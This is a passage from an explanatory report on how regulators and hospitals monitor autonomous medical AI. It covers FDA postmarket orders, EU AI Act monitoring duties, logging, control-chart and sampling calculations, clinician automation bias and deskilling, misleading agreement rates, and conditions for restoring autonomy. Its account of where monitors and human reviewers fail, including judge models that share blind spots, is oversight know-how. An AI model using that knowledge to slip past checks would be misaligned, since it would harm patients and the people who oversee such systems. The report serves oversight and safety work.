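The four insulin systems act without a person's approval, so the FDA has at least used the power where it matters most. But it seems to be studying a type of product rather than responding to incidents. Insulet's order dates from December 2022, about a year before the decimal-point recall, and three competing makers have similar orders. The FDA has issued orders in large batches before, for orthopaedic devices in 2011 and apparently for surgical mesh in 2012, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

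The database lists 12 of the 22 studies as delayed and one as noncompliant. The delayed studies include the iLet study and the SmartAdjust study, which was ordered more than three years ago.

The FDA is unlikely to issue many more orders soon. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency considers its authority for such studies limited and has acknowledged lacking the resources to expand them much. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 encourages makers of AI devices to submit a plan for monitoring performance but generally doesn't require one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

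Quality-system rules already require every medical device manufacturer to track feedback and handle complaints, as the Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out in a quote in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Device makers argue that AI therefore needs no monitoring rules of its own. But a complaint depends on somebody noticing a problem, which is less likely when no clinician looks at the individual decision. The project described in Cohen (2025), *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's adverse-event data on about 950 AI devices and found the existing system insufficient for assessing whether they were safe and effective.

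### Article 72 in the European Union

The EU relies more on a standing duty to monitor. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Makers of medical devices already have a similar duty under Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation, and they will be able to combine the two.

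Article 72 requires routine surveillance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The closest European equivalent of a Section 522 order is in the Medical Device Regulation, which lets a notified body, when certifying a device, require the manufacturer to run a specific follow-up study.

Article 72 largely lets the provider choose what to measure. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* sorts the measures into technical ones, such as error rates and software updates; clinical ones, such as late diagnoses and how often doctors override the system; and organisational ones, such as staff training and use outside the approved purpose.

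### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: a clinician reviews the same case and decides differently | Errors that nobody complained about | Clinicians also disagree with each other |
| Overrides: a user stops or reverses an action | Problems that users can see at once | A fall may mean better software or less attentive users |
| Escalations: the system hands a case to a person | Cases the system can't handle | A fall may mean that it keeps cases it should hand over |
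| Near misses: a dangerous action that happened to hurt nobody | Serious faults before anyone is injured | Staff have to notice and report them |
| Patient outcomes | Actual harm | They arrive late and have many causes |
| Software changes | The point from which earlier results may no longer apply | A change in another program can matter as much |

Several of these measures are ambiguous unless they are read together. If overrides fall while disagreement in a separate review stays level, users are probably paying less attention. If both fall, the software may have improved.

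Gaube and colleagues recommend looking for clusters of overrides, because several reversals of the same kind of decision suggest a common cause. They also list indirect signals such as IT support tickets and unusual processing times. Senior clinicians and safety staff would review the signals weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, sudden change in performance or software update.

Disagreement between a system and human experts is the measure most at risk when the system starts acting alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that British hospitals check the quality of X-ray reports partly by auditing discrepancies, which they can no longer do once radiologists stop taking part in the reporting. The hospital then has to collect this evidence deliberately, and the paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays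 that the AI has called normal.

Patient outcomes are often a poor early warning, although they seem the most important measure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) identifies missing or delayed information about the correct answer as a main obstacle to detecting problems. The paper also warns that a stable average can hide poor performance for some ethnic groups, so the hospital needs to break its figures down by group. Each group's sample is then smaller, so its errors take longer to detect.

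Software changes include more than a new AI model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists thresholds, data interfaces and data preparation code among the details that can alter a result. It recommends using a locked version for each release and reassessing the performance claims when someone retrains the model or changes a threshold.

Some hospitals may want a second AI, often called a judge, to check the first. The judge can review every case, but it can share the first system's blind spots, and its behaviour can change over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already assessed, which shows whether its behaviour has changed. Clinicians also need to review new cases, because the fixed set can't show whether the judge is reliable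 for current patients. Their sample should include outputs the judge accepted as well as those it rejected.

One language model may do dozens of jobs in the same hospital, which further complicates monitoring. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring each capability across all the tasks that use it. If the model starts leaving drugs out of discharge summaries, for example, the hospital would also check referral letters for the same omission. This works only if different departments record their use of the model in the same way.

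### Logs, and who holds them

An investigator needs records that show what the system did and what information it had at the time. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) lists inputs, outputs, system states and errors as the things to record, with synchronised times and in a searchable form. To recognise an autonomous deviation, the investigator also needs a record of the limits that applied that day. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rule was in force at the time of a renewal in March or the hospital only wrote it in April.

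*Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for giving AI agents machine-readable rules, includes an example for an AI that sorts patients by urgency. For each case, a log records the rule that led to the action, the system's confidence, the number of missing vital signs and the model version. The clinic keeps the log for 365 days, and a clinical governance board reviews the results every 14 days.

The manufacturer and the hospital often hold different parts of the record. A company that runs the software on its own servers has the inputs and outputs, while the hospital knows what happened to the patient. *Logging and incident management*, from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), explains that European rules require the supplier to monitor the system and the organisation using it to keep the automatic logs. The AI Act requires users to keep the logs they control for at least six months,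 which may be too short if a missed cancer is discovered later than that.

A hospital should settle access to the system's logs in the purchase contract. After an incident, the authority should get the logs directly from the system where possible, instead of relying on the company to provide them, as the California DMV relied on Cruise for its crash video.

### What a 5% sample can detect

Suppose an AI system makes 400 decisions a week, and clinicians review a random 5% of them afterwards, the lower end of the range in Utah's last phase. That is 20 reviews a week, or 80 in four weeks. A fault then raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 3%. Assuming that the reviewers recognise every error they see, the chances after four weeks are:

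| Serious errors among the 80 reviewed decisions | If the rate is still 1% | If the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9% |
| Exactly one | 36% | 22% |
| Two | 14% | 26% |
| Three or more | 5% | 43% |

At the higher rate, reviewers have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one error. They would have a 55% chance even if nothing had changed, so seeing one error does little to show that the rate has risen. Exactly one error is more likely at the old rate than at the higher one.

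The hospital could wait for three errors before responding. This would give a false alarm only 5% of the time, but it would miss the fault more than half the time. The system would make about 48 serious errors in the four weeks, and about 46 of them would go unreviewed.

Reviewing every high-risk case can improve on this. Suppose 40 of the 400 weekly decisions are high-risk, for example because they involve blood thinners, and half of all serious errors occur among them. Clinicians review all 40 and 5% of the other 360, or 58 decisions a week. At the higher error rate, they would find about 25 of the 48 errors in four weeks, and the other 23 would go unreviewed.

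They would also recognise the change sooner. The high-risk group would normally produce about two serious errors a week, and six after the fault. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds five or more in a week, it has a 74% chance of catching the fault in the first week and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal week.

Part of this improvement comes from doing almost three times as many reviews, and part from choosing the right cases. If clinicians did the same 58 reviews on random cases, about 41 errors would still pass unreviewed in four weeks.

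The calculation depends on the hospital knowing which cases are risky. If the fault affects cases that everybody considers safe, the hospital can find it only through the random sample, so it needs to review both a random sample and the high-risk cases. It should also report the two sets of results separately, because the error rate among high-risk cases would exaggerate the rate for the whole system.

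All these reviews take place after the system has acted, so by the time they reveal a fault, some patients will already have taken the wrong drug. If clinicians reviewed the 40 high-risk cases before the system acted, they could prevent those errors as well as count them.

### How a control chart works

Performance varies even when nothing is wrong, so hospital staff who investigated every dip would soon tire of false alarms. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period.

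A control chart sets a limit in advance for how much variation to tolerate. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence from one case to the next, so it can detect a small change that persists. For the system above, it works as follows:

1. **Choose the two rates to tell apart.** Here they are 1%, the normal rate, and 3%, the rate that would be unacceptable.
2. **Give each result a score.** An error is three times as likely at the 3% rate, so it counts as evidence of a fault. A correct decision is slightly less likely at that rate (97% against 99%), so it counts a little the other way. The scores are the logarithms of these ratios, about 1.10 and −0.02. For convenience, multiply both so that an error adds 54 points and a correct decision subtracts 1.
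3. **Keep a running total, but never let it fall below zero.** Without this floor, a long good period would build up credit that could hide a new fault.
4. **Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit,** such as 100.

Suppose reviewers find an error halfway through the second week, and the next ten decisions are correct. The total is then 44. The third week has no errors, and the total falls to 24. An error at the start of the fourth week raises it to 78, and 19 correct decisions bring it down to 59. In the fifth week, five more correct decisions lower it to 54, and then a third error raises it to 108 and sets off the alarm.

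With a limit of 100 and 20 reviews a week, the chart would take just under six weeks on average to detect a rise to 3%, and would give a false alarm about once every nine months. Raising the limit to 150 would reduce false alarms to about one every two years and eight months, but detection would take more than nine weeks. More reviews can improve both, which changing the limit alone cannot. If clinicians did 40 random reviews a week, the chart would detect the fault in half the time, but false alarms would be twice as frequent unless the hospital also raised the limit.

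A CUSUM detects gradual or moderate changes better than a monthly count does, but it does not replace judgement about a single very serious error. If the system prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, the hospital should investigate immediately, even if the total is only 54.

### When a successful treatment makes the AI look wrong

A chart can also mislead if the AI's prediction changes what happens to the patient. Suppose software correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so 40 would develop it without extra treatment. Doctors give all 100 antibiotics early, which prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop septic shock, so the software's estimate looks twice as high as it should have been.

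The error can also look like a decline in accuracy over time. If doctors at first treat only half of these patients, 30 of the 100 will develop septic shock. As doctors come to trust the software and treat everyone, the number falls to 20. On a chart, the predictions appear to get worse, although the software has not changed and patients are doing better.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study this problem and a possible solution. Monitoring could use only patients who didn't receive the extra treatment, since the prediction hasn't altered their outcomes. But these patients mostly had low predicted risks, so their overall error rate isn't representative. Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with similar scores. For example, they check whether about 10% of the untreated patients whom the software gave a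 10% risk still have the bad outcome.

This comparison is valid if the monitoring accounts for everything that affects both the doctor's decision to treat and the patient's risk. If doctors rely on something outside the data, such as how ill a patient looks, the comparison can still work as long as this biases the results by the same amount throughout. The bias then cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

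Neither condition is easy to check. Feng and colleagues also used simulations to study how excessive trust can delay detection. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high score, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain for comparison.

One version of the CUSUM chart was tested on data about a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the calculator was left unchanged, while a calculator that engineers continually retrained stayed accurate. The method can therefore detect a real change in past data, but a hospital using it live would also have to handle late and missing records.

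Software that acts alone makes the problem worse, because it treats every patient it classifies as high risk and leaves no untreated high-risk patients for comparison. The hospital could withhold treatment from some of them at random, but this would rarely be ethical. Clinicians can instead judge a sample of the software's decisions on the information available at the time, without being told the patients' outcomes.

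### What hospitals have found

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, describing how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself. Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day. Staff check usage, failures and changes in the incoming images every week, partly with control charts. Once a year they review each algorithm in depth and ask its users for feedback.

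The weekly check found that two algorithms had stopped running. One no longer received scans because the descriptions attached to them had changed, and a change to the hospital's computer systems had disconnected the other. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it had often learned of missing results from radiologists.

A more complicated fault took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and specialists had to do the work by hand. The median time for a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. Staff reported individual failures, but each looked different. Only the annual review found that the algorithm couldn't handle the large images and thin slices that often came from a new kind of CT scanner. By then the monthly failure rate had been rising for much of 2024.

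These were failures to produce any result, which are the easiest kind to count. Cook and colleagues note that they still need a person to recognise a result that is complete but wrong. People also review the output of all 17 algorithms, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly Mayo would detect a deviation by software acting alone. Frequent monitoring also doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis, because a weekly count can find a fault that nobody understands until the following year.

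Mayo has far more staff to monitor AI than most hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those didn't check continuously for drift. Because few tools monitor all of a hospital's AI, Salwei, Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University studied what users would need from such a system (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025).

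Coleman and Pencina suggest two ways to reduce the work. For some devices, a hospital could periodically rerun the manufacturer's original tests and lengthen the interval each time the results stay stable. This takes little work, but the old test cases may not resemble the hospital's current patients, and the interval should get shorter again after an incident. Hospitals that use the same device could also pool summary results in a shared registry. That would help most with rare faults, since 20 hospitals that each see one odd case a year could recognise a pattern that none could see alone.

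### Reports that nobody acts on

Monitoring may produce figures that nobody uses. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions improvised their AI monitoring. One senior official at a major academic hospital recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then settled for an annual check. Another described looking at a tool's performance "at some time point down the road".

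Lack of staff is part of the reason. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, warns that most health systems don't have the people or money for comprehensive monitoring. It describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each AI model. This brings in the right expertise, but each of the three can assume that another will act.

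The best answer to this objection is to decide in advance what each result will lead to. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care already uses. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what that person must do. The plan covers whether the system is running properly, whether its results remain accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. The framework's existence doesn't prove that staff always follow it.

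The response should also suit the danger. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends setting tolerances according to the harm an error could do, with stronger action as results get worse. For the system with 400 decisions a week, a hospital could use a plan like this:

| Result | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM total reaches 100 | Independent clinicians review all high-risk decisions from the past month | One week |
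| Total reaches 150 | Clinicians approve every high-risk decision before it takes effect | Same day |
| One action outside the authorised scope | Stop that type of action | Immediately |
| Reviewers complete less than 90% of the planned sample | Reduce the number of decisions the system may make until they catch up | The following week |

The last row is included because a missing report can be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. A hospital that falls behind on reviews will find fewer errors, and the delayed Section 522 studies have not yet produced answers to the questions that led the FDA to order them.

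*Policy Cards* applies a similar idea inside the software. In its example, the AI that sorts patients by urgency must never issue a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or assess a patient without vital signs. Doing any of these triggers a plan for taking the system out of use. This is faster than waiting for a committee, but it only covers failures that somebody anticipated.

Thresholds can be badly chosen, and an organisation that sets its own, as Cruise could under NHTSA's order, may be tempted to raise one it has reached. After an incident, an authority should approve the thresholds and any later changes to them. It should also keep the power to intervene when no threshold has been reached, because the next failure may involve something nobody thought to measure.

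The hospital must also be able to carry out the action. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* pairs monitoring with fallback methods for when the AI fails. For prescription renewals, the fallback could be a group of clinicians with enough time to take over the high-risk cases. If the hospital has moved those clinicians to other work, it may have to choose between leaving a faulty system running and leaving patients without their medicines.

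## Human reviewers: how often they catch the system's errors

After an incident, regulators and companies often put a person back in charge of each action. Cruise returned to the road with human drivers, and Waymo continued freeway testing only with trained staff at the wheel. The argument for adding a reviewer has four premises:

1. The reviewer has the information needed to recognise a wrong decision.
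2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer judges independently of the AI.
4. The reviewer can stop the action before it does harm.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of every 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone would get 10% of those 30 cases wrong. If the doctor judges independently of the AI, only about 3 of the 30 errors get past both. If the doctor usually accepts whatever the AI proposes, the number could be close to 30. The tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it is called *automation bias*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

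### Information and time

Gaube and colleagues break the first premise into three conditions. The signs of an error must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. A doctor who sees only the file an AI compiled, as in Utah, can miss an error without being careless, because the file may not show any signs of it.

Human checking works well when the checker knows what the right answer looks like. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes of medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the checker has to notice that something is missing.

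Some faults show up only across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a pattern across thousands. Human review of individual cases therefore can't replace monitoring of the whole system.

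*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more to AI when an answer is hard to check. It cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

Review time is easier to measure than how often reviewers catch errors. In the simulations that *For the record* covers, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, reviewing 400 decisions would take 30 hours, most of one clinician's working week. If a hospital gives the job to someone with a full clinic, probably not all 400 decisions will be properly reviewed.

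*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It found no increase in frequency under time pressure, but the number of affected cases was small, so it could easily have missed a change. Time pressure did appear to make the bias more severe, because performance fell further than the shortage of time alone would explain.

### Whether reviewers judge independently

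In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and gave them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

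These figures show that experts can be misled by wrong suggestions, but they aren't a sound basis for predicting how often a hospital's radiologists would be. The AI was simulated, no patient was at risk, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use. If errors were rarer, radiologists could be misled less often overall, but each error could be harder to catch, since a radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

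An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If the finding holds up, reviewers are least useful in the cases that the AI fails to flag.

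Physicians who know about these weaknesses remain vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

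Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which the advice was unaltered. If performance on those was unaffected, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. The loss might have been larger if everyone had consulted ChatGPT, but NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants did. Because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the 20 hours of training helped, but it did not prevent the drop in scores.

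Wrong advice from people can also mislead reviewers. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second doctor who can see the first doctor's verdict may therefore be no more independent of it than the first doctor was of the AI.

Other trials are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help. The researchers counted only 12 in which adopting the wrong answer made the pathologist less accurate. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses, and that doctors who oversaw the AI identified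 most of them. However, the 6.5% figure leaves out any fabrications the cardiologists missed.

Sánchez suggests that the ease of checking may explain the difference. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the best evidence for human and AI teams, a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and cancers were no more likely to surface between screenings. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the trial didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

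Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In Goh and colleagues' trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2025 review of 52 studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI didn't outperform the AI alone. Distrust of correct answers seems to depend heavily on how the software presents its work. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports 37 cases in which physicians distrusted a correct output from a plain reasoning model, compared with 5 for a version that used tools they could verify. Cases of trust in wrong outputs fell less, from 67 to 49.

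The third premise is therefore unreliable. Reviewers catch anywhere from a small minority of errors to most of them, depending on the task and on how the AI presents its answer. An authority that orders human review after an incident has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, because it can't rely on the detection rate from any of these studies.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

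A reviewer must also be able to do the task unaided, and regular use of AI might erode that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI to detect polyps and 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

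This was an observational study, so something other than the AI, such as differences between patients or the season, may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for less experienced doctors was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards,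 but statistical adjustment removed almost all of the difference between before and after.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the range was from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 15% or 20% is within both ranges, although the studies counted different things. The experienced Norwegians also had less opportunity to rely on the software, because it didn't improve their results even while it was on.

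Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of a reviewer who works with an AI every day. The Norwegian doctors' situation is closer to that of hospital staff who take over after a tool is switched off, and for that case the Norwegian result is mildly reassuring.

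### What each kind of review can still prevent

The fourth premise depends first on timing:

| Arrangement | Errors it can still prevent | Errors it usually can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Any error the reviewer can recognise from the file, such as a wrong dose or an overlooked allergy | Errors due to missing information; harm from the delay itself |
| Review after action | Harm that builds slowly or can be undone, such as a renewal the patient hasn't yet collected; repeats in later patients | Immediate or irreversible harm, such as an overnight insulin overdose |
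| Taking over in real time | Errors that develop slowly enough for an alert person to notice and act | Errors that are over within seconds |

A human supervisor may have only seconds to take over, as in the Cruise crash. The car reached 7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian. If it averaged half that speed, the dragging lasted about four seconds. In that time, a remote supervisor would have had to see the video, understand that a person was under the car and send a command to stop.

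A supervisor must also stay alert to take over in time, and alertness fades. The better the system performs, the less practice the supervisor gets and the longer the wait between emergencies. A safety driver is therefore more useful against frequent small errors than against the kind of rare, severe error that led to the suspension.

Even with enough time, a reviewer needs the permission, skill and willingness to intervene. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, hospitals will have to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Formal authority can have little effect if approving a case takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a phone call, or if productivity targets reward quick acceptance. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether reviewers meet these conditions at work,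 because the participants were answering test cases and had no employer who might object if they stopped the work.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human supervisor with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the supervisor may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

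The prosecution that followed Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a partial example. One of the company's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their predictable loss of attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

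Doctors may face a similar dilemma. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. It is too early to know who will be held responsible in those cases.

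The objection doesn't prove that review is useless. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous errors protects many patients, even if it would be unfair to blame that reviewer for the other half. But the objection does give companies and regulators a reason to question their own motives, since adding a signature is easy and shifts responsibility away from them. Blame should be in proportion to what the reviewer could realistically have seen and stopped.

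### Giving reviewers more control, and testing them

Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided keeps it from influencing their first judgement. This takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. It also doesn't help if the AI compiled the reviewer's file and left something out.

There is little direct evidence that initially hiding the AI's answer from reviewers helps them catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI didn't necessarily do better than the AI alone. That result concerns overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes. Hiding the answer is still worth the extra effort for a sample of cases,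 because it is the only way to learn what the reviewer would have decided alone.

A hospital can insert cases with deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trial. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. Catching 8 of 10 gives the same estimate, but the range of about 49% to 94% is too wide to be of much use.

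The planted errors should resemble the deviation that prompted the review, and should include omissions as well as wrong answers. They should also be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every second case will be more alert than usual. Someone must remove each planted error before it reaches a patient.

Sampling is also less effective when reviewers miss errors. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers recognise every error in a 5% sample, which gave a 91% chance of seeing at least one serious error in four weeks once the error rate had risen to 3%. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 70%.

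A hospital can cap the number of cases per reviewer and check how long each one takes. If a proper review needs several minutes and the logged average is 15 seconds, the hospital can tell that something is wrong without running an experiment. Price goes further and proposes that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited roles in the short term. In the long term, he would have developers test AI with minimal help from clinicians and have experts audit random samples of its work. The long-term plan is sensible for software that can pass such a test, but software that has just failed in use has not yet passed one.

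A reviewer who finds three similar errors in a morning should be able to halt that type of action at once, without asking the company, and shouldn't be penalized for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise the reviewer can only correct errors one at a time while the same fault keeps producing more.

Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which three of six AI recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians who use these warnings still depend on AI, because the models that rate each case can share the first model's blind spots. Explanations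 from the AI itself help less, because a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

### What agreement rates show

Companies often report how often reviewers agree with the AI, as in Utah's 91%, but good and bad reviewers can produce the same figure. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong, and three reviewers check them all:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
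|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct decisions wrongly rejected | 10 | 34 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI | 96.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 13 | 61 | 30 |

Reviewers A and B agree with the system equally often, but A removes more than half of the errors while B doubles them. Reviewer C has the highest agreement rate because C accepts everything without looking. Planting errors would reveal the difference between A and B within weeks, and hiding the system's answers from reviewers would show that C isn't checking them.

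High agreement can also mean that the person and the AI are both wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate and reinforced it, which the researchers called "false confirmation". An agreement rate would count these cases as successes.

Agreement rates are somewhat informative when reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Because the two judgements are then separate, a high rate is reasonable evidence that the AI handles ordinary cases as a doctor would. A sudden fall is worth investigating whether or not reviewers see the AI's answer first. But even blind agreement mostly measures performance on ordinary cases, because they make up nearly all of the total. In the lung pathology trial, a reviewer who accepted every answer would have been right 97.7% of the time and would have caught none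 of the 120 errors.

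## Conditions for restoring autonomy

An authority that has restricted or suspended a system must at some point decide whether to let it act alone again. Four kinds of condition bear on that decision:

1. Engineers have found the cause and fixed it.
2. The repaired system handles the original incident and similar situations correctly.
3. Under supervision, it makes errors at a low enough rate.
4. The operator has been candid and can respond quickly when something goes wrong.

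None of these is enough alone. A repair may be incomplete, as Waymo's was for freeway construction zones, or may introduce a new fault. If the AI learned from examples, engineers may retrain it and see the mistake disappear without knowing what caused it.

Tests can show whether a repair works, but testers choose which situations count as similar to the incident. Software could pass an exact replay because of a new rule that covers only that case. Wider tests also leave gaps. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conditions a self-driving car may meet are too varied for any set of tests to cover.

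Supervised operation exposes the system to situations that nobody thought to test. But it is a poor way to look for a known rare fault, because the incident may never recur in a group as small as the first 250 patients in Utah's pilot.

Candour matters because much of the other evidence usually comes from the company. But an honest company can still have unsafe software. Candour is also hard to specify in a condition, as California's open-ended terms for Cruise showed. An authority can at least check the company's past reports against police records and raw logs. It can also run a drill in which the company must stop the system and produce complete records within a few hours.

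### What an error-free record supports

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it handles n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

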